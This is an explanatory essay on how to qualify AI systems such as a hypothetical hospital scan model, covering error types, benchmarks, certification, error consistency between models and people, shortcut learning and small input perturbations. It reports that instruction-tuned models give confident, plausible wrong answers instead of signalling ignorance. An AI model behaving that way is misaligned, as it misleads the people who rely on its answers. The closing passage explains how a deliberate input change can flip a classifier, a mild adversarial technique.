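# Qualifying AI systems for decisions under uncertainty

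## What qualifying a system means

Qualifying a system means judging, from evidence, that it is fit for one stated use under stated conditions. Engineers and regulators have long made such judgements about instruments, machine parts and software. Qualifying AI systems has become pressing because they now outscore people on many tests and their owners increasingly let them act. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes how AI agents (models that carry out tasks by calling other software) already modify code and manage databases on their own.

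A hypothetical hospital uses a model to read medical scans. For each scan, the model either releases the patient or refers the scan to a doctor. The model is right on 97% of scans, and doctors are right on 95%. The serious failure is releasing a patient with an urgent finding, and the hospital tolerates at most one such release in 1,000 scans. The model's two-point lead doesn't settle whether it may decide alone, because overall accuracy doesn't show how often the model makes this particular error.

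It does not, because the 97% lumps together two errors of very different weight. Suppose that 30 patients in every 1,000 have an urgent finding. Then each of these results fits the scores:

| Who or what reads 1,000 scans | Right | False alarms | Urgent cases released |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A cautious model | 970 | 30 | 0 |
| A model with some misses | 970 | 25 | 5 |
| A rule that releases everybody | 970 | 0 | 30 |
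| Doctors | 950 | 49 | 1 |

The rule that releases everybody scores 97% without using the scan, but it releases thirty times as many urgent cases as the hospital tolerates. The doctors have the lowest score in the table but stay within the limit. Somebody who knows only the two percentages cannot tell whether the hospital has bought the cautious model or something much worse.

### Predictions, decisions and two kinds of uncertainty

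A prediction is an estimate of how things stand, for instance that a patient has a 2% chance of an urgent finding. Choosing an action also requires judging how bad each possible mistake would be, which an accuracy figure doesn't measure. If a radiologist is free in the next room, a 2% chance is ample reason to refer the patient. In a field clinic two days from the nearest radiologist, the doctor in charge might release the same patient on the same estimate.

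It also matters whether a person reviews the model's prediction before it affects a patient. Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent which succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable as an autonomous system. A person who reviews an assistant's output catches some of its failures, while an autonomous system has no such reviewer. So the hospital could reasonably accept the model as a second reader but refuse to let it release patients, even though the model and its score are the same in both roles.

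Statisticians distinguish two sources of wrong predictions. One is chance in the world, called aleatory uncertainty. For example, a bleed may be too small for the scanner to resolve, so two patients with identical images can turn out differently, and the most any reader can give from the image is the odds. The other source, epistemic uncertainty, comes from gaps in what the model has learned. The training data may have held too few scans of a rare condition for the model to predict it correctly. More training data reduces epistemic uncertainty but doesn't help with the small bleed, for which the hospital needs another kind of examination. An output of "50%" can reflect either source or both.

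*Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) applies the same pair of ideas to the person who assesses a system. If a frozen, deterministic program fails on some input, it will fail on that input every time, given the same internal state. The assessor still has to speak of a probability of failure, because they don't fully know which inputs trigger failures (the epistemic part) and can't foresee which inputs will arrive (the aleatory part). A failure rate therefore depends on both the system and how it is used. Two hospitals can run identical copies of the scan model and see different rates because they treat different patients.

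### Benchmarks, qualification and certificates

A benchmark is a selected set of tasks with a scoring procedure, and researchers use it mainly to compare models. Zhao objects to inferring reliability from a benchmark score because tests serve different purposes. Some testing is meant to find faults, so it deliberately favours hard or suspicious cases. Acceptance testing treats the system as if it were already in service, to determine whether the evidence supports a claim about the remaining risk. Zhao compares fault-finding to driving practice, in which an instructor repeats the difficult manoeuvres, and acceptance testing to the driving examination, in which an examiner follows a protocol meant to resemble ordinary driving. Benchmarks made of difficult, curated problems are more like driving practice than the examination.

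Removing many rare faults from a system can lower its failure rate less than removing one frequent fault. In an old study of nine large IBM software products that Zhao cites, about a third of the observed faults each surfaced on average once in roughly 5,000 years of use. By Zhao's illustrative arithmetic, removing 100 such faults lowers the failure rate by 0.02 failures a year, while removing one fault that surfaces every five years lowers it by 0.2. A test set full of rare tumours could likewise expose dozens of weaknesses in the scan model that would never matter at this hospital, and miss one that matters every week.

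Zhao accepts that benchmark results can still contribute to a reliability assessment when the sampling matches the intended use, or when a justified argument connects the two. If the hospital's 97% came from a random sample of its own recent scans, it would be much stronger evidence than the same figure from a public collection, but the hospital would still need to break it down by type of error.

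Qualifying a system starts with specifying its use. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) qualifies tools for drug development, such as biological markers. Its *Drug Development Tool (DDT) Qualification Programs* defines qualification as a conclusion that people can rely on a tool for a specific interpretation and application within a stated "context of use". That context sets the boundaries within which the available data justify using the tool, and widening them requires more data. For tools used to develop medical devices, the FDA also asks applicants to propose performance criteria in a plan, then submit documented evidence comparing the tool's actual performance with those criteria.

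The FDA (2025) announced on 8 December that its drug programme had qualified its first AI drug development tool, AIM-NASH, which scores fat, inflammation and scarring in images of liver biopsies. Its context of use is limited to helping pathologists in clinical trials for one liver disease, MASH. Pathologists review the whole slide along with the tool's output, accept or reject each score, and remain fully responsible for the final reading. In the validation studies, readings made with the tool agreed with an expert consensus about as well as individual pathologists' readings did, which was enough to qualify it for an assisting role. The decision does not support scoring biopsies without a pathologist or diagnosing patients outside a trial, and it would not have done so even if the tool had come out two points ahead on a test.

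The International Organization for Standardization's page *Conformity assessment* describes certification as written assurance from an independent body that a product, process, service or system meets specific requirements. The value of a certificate therefore depends on which requirements the body checked. For example, a data security certificate for the scan model could be valid but irrelevant to whether the model misses findings.

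Certificates for management systems are the most likely to mislead a buyer. ISO describes ISO/IEC 42001 as a set of requirements for establishing, maintaining and continually improving an organisation's "AI management system". *ISO 42001 requirements explained*, by the certification company TÜV NORD, contrasts it with a technical standard that would specify how to design an individual AI system. A vendor could therefore hold the certificate for its policies, audits and controls even if nobody has measured how often its model releases an urgent case. Meeting the standard also does not automatically satisfy the EU's AI Act, since the standard's goals and definitions do not align with those of the quality management system the Act requires, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

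### The three parts of a reliability claim

If neither a score nor a certificate of good management is enough, the hospital needs a claim about the model itself. In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) hold that reliability is meaningful only with a definition of failure, an operating envelope and documented evidence. The operating envelope is the set of inputs, users, tools and surroundings to which the claim is meant to apply.

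A complete claim about the scan model might be that a documented test shows, with 95% confidence, that the current version releases a patient with an urgent finding no more than once in 1,000 scans of adult outpatients on this hospital's current machines. The 95% confidence means that the test procedure would pass a model above the limit at most one time in 20. Zhao gives a similar claim for a customer-support model, which is to be accepted for billing disputes only if the upper 95% confidence bound on serious failures is below 2.5% of conversations. Unlike "highly accurate", these claims are specific enough to turn out to be false. The numbers in both are hypothetical.

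Without a definition of failure, the claim is only "reliable on outpatients, as tests have shown", and the vendor may count wrong labels as failures while the hospital counts urgent patients who were released. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) follows an international vocabulary standard in separating a fault in a system from a failure, which is the inability to perform a required function within specified limits. A model has a fault if it has learned to rely on a mark that one scanner prints on its images, and a failure occurs when that fault leads to the release of an urgent case.

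The definition must also specify how to count referrals. Pan and colleagues count a system as behaving reliably when it detects that its reasoning lacks support and passes the case to a person. That seems right, but a model that referred every scan would then never fail, so the hospital would want a separate limit on referrals. Pan and colleagues also count unacceptable processes, such as privacy breaches and unauthorised actions, as failures even when the answer is correct. Somebody must also decide afterwards whether a finding was urgent. Zhao calls this procedure the oracle and warns that it can err too. If the reviewing radiologist misses the same bleed as the model, the model's error is recorded as a success.

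Without the envelope, the same model can satisfy the claim in one setting and violate it in another. Suppose the model misses 2% of urgent findings wherever it works. Among outpatients, 3% of whom have such a finding, it releases 0.6 urgent cases per 1,000 scans, which is within the limit. In an emergency department where 20% of patients have one, it releases 4 per 1,000, which is over the limit even though its miss rate is the same. Zhao reports a comparable spread for an older language model, GPT-4o, which scored 90.9% on one reading-comprehension test set and 55.2% on another. A user whose work was 90% easier material and 10% harder material would get about 87% right answers, and a user with the reverse mix would get about 59%.

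Missing evidence is harder to notice because the sentence on the certificate can stay the same. Suppose the hospital had tested the model on 200 scans and it had released no urgent cases. A model with five times the tolerated failure rate would get the same result more than a third of the time.

Even a long record can mislead if it lacks a measure of exposure, such as miles driven. In an example from Pan and colleagues, four companies testing self-driving cars on public roads in California reported 479 disengagements, or exits from autonomous mode, between December 2017 and November 2019. Waymo had the most, 224, and Zoox had 58, but Waymo had only 0.083 per 1,000 miles, compared with 0.593 for Zoox. Pan and colleagues also point out that a disengagement is only a stand-in for danger, because defining failure this way misses hazardous driving in which nobody took over. A record that is good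 evidence about disengagements is therefore much weaker evidence about safety.

Evidence also goes out of date. Pan and colleagues treat it as valid only while the conditions stay materially unchanged, and they say any affected part should be retested when someone changes the model, a prompt, a tool or the workflow. If the vendor updates the scan model, the hospital's existing evidence is about the previous version.

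Qualifying a system involves generalizing from past cases to future ones, and a few technical terms describe that step. Distribution shift is a difference between the cases a system was trained or tested on and those it receives in use, which can occur when images come from a new scanner. Exchangeability is the assumption that reordering past and future cases would not change their joint probability, and many statistical guarantees depend on it. Coverage is the share of cases in which a predicted set or interval contains the true answer. If a model lists several possible diagnoses for each patient and the true one is on the list nine times in ten, its coverage is 90%.

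A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. For example, 80% of the answers it gives at 80% confidence are right. Calibration does not necessarily show which answers are more likely to be wrong. If the scan model attached 97% confidence to every answer, it would be perfectly calibrated on its test, but the hospital could not use the confidence scores to tell which 30 scans in 1,000 it had got wrong. The scores would also need discrimination, the ability to rank right answers above wrong ones.

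## Why an exam that qualifies a person may not qualify a model

The hospital's radiologists got their jobs partly by passing examinations. An examination covers a few hundred cases at most, and a radiologist goes on to read many thousands. The hospital still has good reason to trust the result, because it knows a lot about how people's abilities hang together. The case for licensing somebody on a short examination rests on four premises:

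- Whoever solves hard cases also solves easy ones, so examiners can spend the paper on hard cases.
- Errors fall where examiners expect them, so a paper on the known trouble spots will expose most weaknesses.
- Observers can generalise from what they see, so a supervisor who watches a trainee for a while knows what to hand over.
- A second opinion errs independently, so a colleague will usually catch what slips through.

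These premises are only roughly true even of people. An experienced radiologist will sometimes miss an obvious fracture at the end of a shift. But the premises hold often enough that a person's pass supports a much wider claim than the one the examiners tested. A model's mark on the same exam, even if higher, would support that wider claim only if the premises were roughly true of the model too.

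### Hard cases and easy ones

*Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024) tested 32 language models released between 2020 and 2023: ten GPT models from OpenAI, ten LLaMA models from Meta and twelve BLOOM models from the open BigScience project. The models added numbers of up to 100 digits, solved anagrams, named the largest city within a given distance of another city, answered science questions, and reworked short texts such as meeting agendas.

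Zhou and colleagues surveyed people about how hard they expected each item to be, then fitted a score from 0 to 100 that estimates the percentage of people who would fail it. For a sum, the score depends on the number of carries. They phrased each task in 15 ways and sorted the models' answers into correct, incorrect and avoidant (refusals and replies that don't answer the question).

The models' accuracy fell as items became harder for people, but they still made errors at almost every level of difficulty. The exception was science, where GPT-4 was almost perfect up to medium difficulty. No LLaMA model got 60% of the easiest items right, after adjusting for guessing on the science questions. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5-turbo mainly on items of medium and high difficulty, with no clear gain on easy ones. Zhou and colleagues give the example of models that can add numbers of 50 digits or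 more but fail on "Add 3913 and 92".

The models also gave fewer signs of having reached their limits. A person who doesn't know the answer will often leave the question blank, and examiners learn something from the blanks. The older models, which developers had not yet tuned to follow instructions, often left questions unanswered too. The tuned models mostly gave plausible wrong answers instead. GPT-4 almost never avoided a question, and across the models avoidance seldom increased with difficulty.

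These results are out of date. Zhou and colleagues left out models that reason at length or call other software, and they warned that such models might behave differently. *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) provides newer evidence on two openly available reasoning models, using puzzles from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. On 400 puzzles, Qwen3.5-27B was right in 81% of its attempts and GPT-OSS-120B in 72% at its highest reasoning setting. People are right in about 60% of single attempts.

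Solving puzzles that people find hard does not guarantee that a model can solve the ones people find easy. People's success rates on the puzzles were only weakly related to a model's, with a rank correlation of 0.30 to 0.34, where 1 would mean the same order of difficulty and 0 no relation. Noise in the success rates would lower any correlation, but different models and settings correlated with one another at 0.49 to 0.82 on the same puzzles. So a reasoning model can beat the average person overall and still fail on puzzles that most people solve.

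*Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics* offers more support for the premise. The five models came close to full marks on multiple-choice questions, and their errors clustered where a genetics examiner would have expected them, in questions that call for Bayesian reasoning about probabilities or involve unsettled science. This suggests that the questions examiners expect to be hard can also be the ones models get wrong, in a narrow field with exam-style questions. The paper warns against treating the models' accuracy as clinical reliability.

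Errors on easy scans matter to the hospital because most scans are easy. Suppose that 900 of every 1,000 scans are easy and 100 are hard, and that a model misreads 1% of the easy ones and 5% of the hard ones. It makes nine errors on easy scans and five on hard ones. Examiners can test a human candidate on hard scans alone at little risk, but the same exam would miss the kind of error this model makes most often.

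### Where the errors fall

Examiners also pick cases that they know from experience people get wrong, such as a small bleed or a fracture hidden behind another bone. These cases may not expose a model's weaknesses if the model fails on different scans than people do. We can't tell whether it does by comparing its accuracy with a doctor's, and measuring how often the two agree helps little. *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (2021) points out that two decision-makers who are each right 95% of the time will agree on at least 90% of cases, even if they never get the same case wrong.

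Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, proposed a measure called error consistency, which corrects for this. It applies an older statistic, Cohen's kappa, to whether each answer is right or wrong:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Observed agreement is the share of cases that both decision-makers get right or both get wrong. Chance agreement is the share expected if their errors were independent, which is the product of the two accuracies plus the product of the two error rates. A κ of 0 means the errors overlap no more than they would by chance, and a κ of 1 means both err on exactly the same cases.

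The scan model is right on 97% of scans and a typical doctor on 95%, so chance agreement is 0.97 × 0.95 + 0.03 × 0.05 = 0.923. In 1,000 scans the model makes 30 errors and the doctor 50. What κ comes to depends on how many of those errors they share:

| Errors in common | Both right or both wrong | κ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 92.0% | −0.04 |
| 1.5 (the chance level) | 92.3% | 0 |
| 15 | 95.0% | 0.35 |
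| 30 (all the model's errors) | 98.0% | 0.74 |

Agreement looks high in every row, although the model in the top row makes errors a doctor would never make and the model in the bottom row only repeats a doctor's errors. κ gets no higher than 0.74 because the doctor makes 20 more errors than the model. Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025) show in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* that a difference in accuracy always limits κ in this way. They also prove that when the two accuracies are equal, κ is the share of answers that one party would have to copy from the other, while answering the rest independently, to produce the overlap.

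Geirhos and colleagues showed people images of everyday objects for a fifth of a second each and asked them to choose among 16 categories. Image-recognition networks then classified the same images. In one set, the texture of one object covered the shape of another. On these images, κ averaged 0.331 between two people but only 0.068 between a person and ResNet-50, a standard network. It averaged 0.066 between a person and CORnet-S, which its designers modelled on the primate visual system. Networks that scored higher on ordinary photographs were closer to people on silhouettes, but not on these images or on line drawings.

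A κ near zero removes a safety margin that examiners rely on. A person who scores 95% on an exam made up of difficult cases will probably do better than 95% on routine work. But if a model's errors are unrelated to people's, the cases people find difficult are no harder than average for the model, so a model that scores 95% on the same exam will get about 95% on routine work too.

Later studies mostly find a smaller gap. In *LAION-C* (2025), a test of vision models on heavily distorted images, κ between models and people ranged from 0.15 to 0.45. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) again reports low values between models and people and high values within each group. Klein and colleagues reanalysed an earlier comparison of 52 models with human observers and added the missing confidence intervals. People were still more consistent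 with one another than the models were with people, but the intervals were too wide to show which of two models ranked next to each other was more like a person.

The best recent models have come much closer to people. *More Accurate, Less Human* (Athreya and Malladi, 2026) compared 45 models with ten people on recognising objects from silhouettes. Of the models, 34 were more accurate than the people. Four of those 34, led by Claude Opus 4.6, were also as consistent with people as people were with each other. The other 30 fell short, but their median consistency was 78% of the human level, so they still had a lot in common with people.

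There are reasons for caution in both directions. In 2020, networks already came closer to people on silhouettes than on other altered images, and the test used only 80 silhouettes, while Klein and colleagues recommend at least 1,000 trials. But being more accurate than people lowers the highest κ a model can reach. Athreya and Malladi deny that the shortfall is an artefact of accuracy, but the cap applies to their comparison too, so some of the 30 models may err more like people than their κ suggests.

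A hospital could measure κ on its own scans. For skin images, *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026) pairs each dermatologist with every colleague who judged the same images, averages the κ values, and then does the same for each dermatologist and the machine. But the result is unreliable when accuracy is high. If the scan model and a doctor read only 100 scans, one more shared error would raise κ by 0.26. *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (2026) notes that as a model's accuracy approaches 100%, its κ with people must approach zero, whatever its errors. Klein and colleagues therefore advise using test material on which accuracy is around 75% and no higher than 90%. The hospital would have to collect unusually difficult scans, and the κ it measured might not hold for routine ones.

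#### Familiar mistakes in unfamiliar places

In *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes*, Schneier and Sanders (2025) write that people's errors cluster at the edges of their knowledge and tend to come with an admission of ignorance. Somebody who gets one calculus problem wrong will probably get others wrong, and will often say that they don't know. They write that language models' errors, by contrast, seem to come at random across all topics, so a model might be as likely to claim that cabbages eat goats as to get a calculus problem wrong. The models are also as confident when wrong as when right.

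The essay reports no measurements of its own, and it acknowledges that people share some of the models' strange behaviour. Question wording sways survey respondents as well as models, and both may favour whatever comes to mind first.

LeGris and colleagues measured errors on the grid puzzles. For each wrong answer, they had a language model propose edits to a few lines of a short program that solves the puzzle. They kept an edited program only if it reproduced the wrong answer, allowing up to two mismatched cells on larger grids. They found such a program for 49% of people's wrong attempts and for 51% to 63% of the models', depending on the model and its reasoning setting.

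The recovered programs showed several similarities between people and models. Both groups tended to settle on a rule simpler than the correct one, often one that fitted only some of the examples. The most common type of error for both was choosing the wrong feature. In one puzzle, for example, the least common shape should turn red, but people's most frequent wrong answer was to colour the rightmost shape, which fits the first two examples but not the third. LeGris and colleagues also trained classifiers to tell human errors from machine errors by their programs. For the two most accurate model settings, the classifiers were not reliably better than guessing.

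The models were, however, two to three times as likely as people to insert a needless arithmetic step, while people more often skipped a single step of drawing or colouring. The larger difference was in which puzzles each group found hard, since people's success rates correlated only weakly with the models'. Many of the models' errors were therefore of a familiar kind but occurred on puzzles where an examiner would not have looked for them.

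Schneier and Sanders seem to be wrong that the errors are random and partly right about where they occur. Errors that look scattered to a person can still follow a pattern, and the correlations between the models suggest that these do. But LeGris and colleagues' evidence of shared patterns covers only the half of the errors that small edits could reproduce, and the strangest errors are most likely to be in the other half. A language model also proposed the programs and sorted the errors into types. The comparison doesn't test the claim about confidence.

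Strange errors are also easy to confuse with serious ones. In *Improving Model Safety by Targeted Error Correction*, Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates (2026) call it a "non-human error" when a model mistakes a malignant skin lesion for a benign one. They define the term by the severity of the mistake, without comparing the model with doctors, and acknowledge that people make some of these errors too. Releasing an urgent patient counts against the hospital's limit whether or not a doctor would have done the same. The strangeness of an error affects how likely a test written for doctors is to find it.

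### What an observer can infer

A senior radiologist who watches a trainee read a few dozen scans soon knows which scans the trainee can handle alone. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied whether people can do the same with language models. Participants estimated how likely a model was to answer one question correctly, then saw its answer to a different question and could revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 such judgements on questions from 79 tasks.

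People generalised predictably. They usually saw no connection between two randomly paired questions and did not change their estimate. When they did see one, a wrong answer was more likely to change their minds than a right one. A small language model could predict from the questions whether someone would revise an estimate. Vafa and colleagues used it to work out what people would expect of eight other language models, then compared those expectations with what the eight models got right.

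The comparison depended heavily on how much a wrong answer mattered. For a user who hands over a question once they are more than 50% sure of a right answer, people's expectations were most accurate for GPT-4, with a score of 0.569 out of 1. For a user who insists on 99%, GPT-4 came last with 0.379. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can induce false confidence, but the differences at 99% were tiny. The best of the eight models, the much smaller Alpaca, scored 0.392. The scores are better evidence that GPT-4's clear lead disappeared when wrong answers mattered a lot.

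Vafa and colleagues also show how a more capable model can serve its users worse than a less capable one. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic, while another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but fails at single-variable calculus, which is simpler. Users of the first model soon see its limits and give it only arithmetic questions, all of which it gets right. Users of the second see it solve advanced problems and give it all three kinds of question. If the three kinds are equally common, it gets a third of them wrong.

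That argument holds for any model with such gaps, but the measurements come from 2023 models and from people who had seen only one answer. A supervisor would normally see many more answers before deciding.

*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on 577 adults in the United States, with hypotheses registered in advance. Each participant watched an AI tool draw ten diagrams and fail on one, three or five of them. The researchers had planted the errors on either the simplest diagrams or the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, earning 50 cents for each success.

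As expected, more errors led to lower bids, which averaged 27 cents after one error, 24 after three and 21 after five. The researchers also expected errors on easy diagrams to lower bids more than errors on hard ones. Bids averaged 23 cents after easy errors and 25 cents after hard ones, but the difference was not statistically significant. The participants seem mostly to have counted the errors, whereas an examiner who saw a candidate fail the simplest question on an exam would start to doubt the candidate's other answers.

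One null result with planted errors can't show that people ignore easy failures in general. On a questionnaire, participants' opinion of how useful AI is did fall more after errors on easy diagrams. Anthis and colleagues suggest that both groups found the pattern easy to learn, since the tool failed on either the small diagrams or the large ones. They point out that calculators are very unlike people, yet everybody knows what to use them for. An observer can therefore learn to predict a system with odd abilities if the oddities are regular. The weak spots that Zhou and colleagues found were much less regular.

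Having people check each of the model's answers doesn't solve the problem either. Zhou and colleagues asked people to judge whether models' answers were correct. The participants accepted few enough wrong answers for the model and checker together to be safe only on easy additions and on anagrams across a wider range of difficulty. Anyone can quickly verify an answer to either task. Most participants were not experts, and radiologists would presumably do better at checking a model's reading of a scan, but that is harder to verify than the solution to an anagram.

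### Second opinions

A second reader helps to the extent that the two readers miss different things. Suppose the scan model releases 5 of the 30 urgent cases in every 1,000 scans, five times what the hospital tolerates. The hospital adds a second reader who also misses one urgent case in six, and it releases a patient only if both readers agree. Because the two miss rates are equal, κ on the urgent scans is the share of decisions that one reader in effect copies from the other. The number of urgent patients who still go home then depends on κ:

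| κ between the two readers | Pairs for which Geirhos and colleagues found roughly this value | Urgent cases released per 1,000 scans |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | None: fully independent errors | 0.8 |
| 0.07 | A person and an image network | 1.1 |
| 0.33 | Two people | 2.2 |
| 0.7 | Two image networks | 3.8 |

The κ values come from altered pictures of everyday objects, so the right-hand column illustrates how little a second model may add but does not predict results for scans. In the last row, a κ of 0.7 means that the second reader repeats 70% of the first reader's misses outright and a sixth of the rest by chance.

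Choosing a second model of a different design does not guarantee independent errors either. In Geirhos and colleagues' line-drawing test, the highest κ, 0.793, was between two networks from different families, one with 18 layers and one with 121. They concluded that combining such networks may be less effective than one would like.

Language models share errors too. In the genetics test, models from different families chose the same wrong options on the hardest questions. The researchers suspect shared associations or overlapping training data but could not identify the cause. In LeGris and colleagues' puzzles, success rates correlated much more strongly between model settings than between models and people, partly because three of the four settings used the same model, GPT-OSS-120B, with different amounts of reasoning.

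The most detailed evidence comes from *Reading Right, Acting Wrong* (2026), which covers systems that choose actions without long reasoning. It counts errors in which a system got every relevant fact right but still chose the wrong action. Fourteen competent systems made 53,382 such errors. Of these, 56% fell in situations where at least seven of the fourteen failed, compared with the 16% expected if each system had made as many errors but independently of the others. All fourteen failed in the same 141 situations, while none would be expected by chance.

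Using a model that reasons for longer only partly solved the problem. GPT-6.1 chose correctly in 88% of all the situations compared, but in only 40% of the 141. Lower accuracy there is unsurprising, because fourteen other systems had already chosen wrongly in those situations. But if a hospital used GPT-6.1 to check one of the faster systems, the check would be least reliable in situations like these, where the faster system most needs correcting.

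A doctor and a model make a more promising pair, because the low κ that makes a doctors' examination a poor test of the model also makes a doctor a good check on it. If the values in the table carried over to scans, a doctor paired with a model would miss half as many urgent cases as two equally skilled doctors. This calculation assumes that the doctor reads the scan before seeing the model's answer. A doctor who only reviews the model's conclusion is in much the same position as Zhou and colleagues' participants, who accepted many wrong answers.

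### Which premises fail for which systems

The hospital's model is an image classifier, and good evidence contradicts two of the premises for ordinary image classifiers. They mostly err on different images from people, and they share many errors with one another. A few of the newest general-purpose models do err on the same images as people, but only when the images are silhouettes. Nobody has measured the scan model's κ with the hospital's doctors, so the hospital should assume it is low when designing a test. When considering whether to buy a second model as a check, the hospital should assume that the κ between the two models is high.

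For the general-purpose language models of 2020 to 2023, success on hard questions did not guarantee success on easy ones, and people's expectations of the models were unreliable when the stakes were high. It would be wrong to apply those failure rates to current models. But the reasoning models that LeGris and colleagues tested still struggled with different puzzles than people did, which is reason enough to keep easy cases in the exam. The genetics results suggest that success on hard cases may still predict success on easy ones in a well-defined subject, but a hospital would need to check this for its own subject before relying on it.

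Independence has the weakest support of the four assumptions. It fails in every comparison between models described here and is only roughly true of people.

A random sample of the hospital's own scans contains easy, hard and odd cases in roughly the proportions in which they arrive, so nobody has to guess in advance where the model will fail. But the sample has to be larger than an exam for a person. Examiners can learn a lot about a person from a few hundred well-chosen cases, whereas a random sample of that size would contain only a handful of urgent findings.

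## Why capable models make unfamiliar errors

The scan model learns what a bleed looks like from examples alone. During training, a program feeds it scans with known labels and adjusts its internal numbers, called weights, to bring its answers closer to the labels. The model can learn to use any pattern in the images that helps predict the label, whether or not a doctor would consider it medically relevant. A trainee radiologist sees far fewer scans but already knows some anatomy and what a scanner is, and so can rule out many of these patterns from the start.

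### Shortcuts

A model has learned a shortcut if it relies on a cue that predicts the label in the training data but is not the thing itself. Suppose the vendor collected its scans from an emergency department and an outpatient clinic, and each scanner prints the site's marker in a corner of the image. Most of the urgent cases came from the emergency department:

| 1,000 of the vendor's scans | Urgent | Not urgent |
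| --- | --- | --- |
| Emergency marker | 485 | 15 |
| Clinic marker | 15 | 485 |

Suppose a model is trained to flag scans with bleeds as urgent, and calling a scan urgent whenever it has an emergency marker gives the right answer on 970 of 1,000 training scans. The model tends to learn this rule early in training, because the marker always has the same shape and position, while bleeds vary in size, shape and position. Once the model uses the marker, only the 30 scans it still gets wrong push it to learn to detect bleeds.

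The model also scores 97% if the vendor tests it on new scans from the same two sites. The hospital then installs it in an outpatient clinic whose scanner prints the clinic marker and where 30 patients in 1,000 have an urgent finding. The model now releases everybody, which is still correct for 97% of patients, so checking its accuracy at the clinic would not reveal the problem. A better check is to paste the emergency marker onto clinic scans and see whether the model's answers change.

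The grid puzzles showed that people take shortcuts too. Of the human errors that LeGris and colleagues could reproduce, 20.9% followed a rule that fits only some of the examples. In the half of the puzzles for which they report details, about four in ten of those rules fitted the first example or examples on the screen but failed on a later one, as if the person had stopped checking. A doctor who knows that a scan came from the emergency department will also expect more urgent findings. But no doctor would treat a printed letter as a sign of disease, so an examiner can guess a doctor's shortcuts more easily than a model's.

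The formula used to score errors during training may also contribute. Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates point out that the standard formula penalises a model according to the probability it gave the right label, regardless of which wrong label it rated most likely. Mistaking a Persian cat for a beagle therefore brings no larger penalty than mistaking it for a Siamese. Their network, trained to name 37 breeds of cat and dog, made 4,280 errors on 18,500 pictures from the web, and 1,843 of those confused the two species. They corrected the errors afterwards and did not train a second network with a different formula, so the experiment shows that such errors can be common but not that the formula causes them.

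### Same score, different model

The vendor's test can't distinguish a model that uses the marker from one that recognises most bleeds, because both score 97%. D'Amour and colleagues described this problem in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020). A training procedure is underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on the test but behave differently in use.

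Which of these models the hospital gets depends on chance. Training usually starts from random weights and takes the scans in random order, so two runs on identical data can produce different models. If the vendor trains ten copies and all ten score 97%, some may rely mainly on the marker and others mainly on the bleeds, and the scores give no reason to prefer one copy to another. A retrained model therefore needs its own evidence, even if the data and the score are the same.

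The puzzles from LeGris and colleagues show a small version of this problem in people. In 1.7% of the reproduced human errors, the person's apparent rule fit every example but gave a different answer from the official one on the test grid, so the examples didn't settle which rule was meant. The figure is probably so low because people, including the puzzle designers, share many assumptions about which rules are likely. Models don't necessarily share those assumptions.

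### Rare tasks and rare answers

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in a very large body of text. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) proposed that one can predict a model's errors from this training task. On this view, a model will do worse when the right answer is an unlikely sequence of words, or when the task rarely appears in the training text, even if the logic is no harder.

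Shift ciphers make a good test. The sender moves every letter forward by a fixed number of places in the alphabet, and the reader moves them back. The procedure is the same for any message and any shift, but some messages are much more probable as English than others, and a shift of 13 is common on the internet while a shift of 12 is rare.

The same researchers repeated some of their tests on o1-preview, an early model trained to reason at length before answering (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024, *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*). It decoded 92% of the most probable messages but only 47% of the least probable. One possible reason is that the model replaces correctly decoded but unusual words with words that are more likely in English.

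Five earlier models did much better on some common tasks than on their rare variants, but this gap had mostly disappeared in o1-preview. It formed acronyms from the first letters of words with 100% accuracy and from the second letters with 99.9%, though it produced far more text in working out the second-letter ones. The gap returned when the researchers made the tasks harder. When every word in a list began with "i", o1-preview was clearly better at sorting the list into alphabetical order than into reverse order. This weakness had not shown up on an easier test because the model scored close to 100% on both variants.

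The model dates from September 2024, so its error rates are out of date. A model can also avoid the problem on tasks like these by writing and running a short program, as McCoy and colleagues suggest. That wouldn't help with work that has no exact procedure. If the hospital used a language model to turn dictated findings into a standard report, it should check the unusual findings with particular care, since the model might replace them with more common ones.

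### Small changes to the input

A change that a person would hardly notice can reverse a model's answer. Suppose a model multiplies each of a scan's 10,000 pixel values by a weight of either 0.1 or −0.1, adds up the results, and classifies the scan as urgent if the total is above zero. Changing one pixel by 0.01 moves the total by 0.001. But somebody who knows the weights can change every pixel by 0.01 in whichever direction lowers the total, reducing it by 10. Random noise of the same size typically moves the total by only about 0.1, because most of the effects cancel out.

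Real networks are more complicated than this, but the arithmetic explains why ordinary scanner noise may do no harm while a deliberate change of the same size does. People have no matching intuition because they don't read a picture by adding up its pixels.

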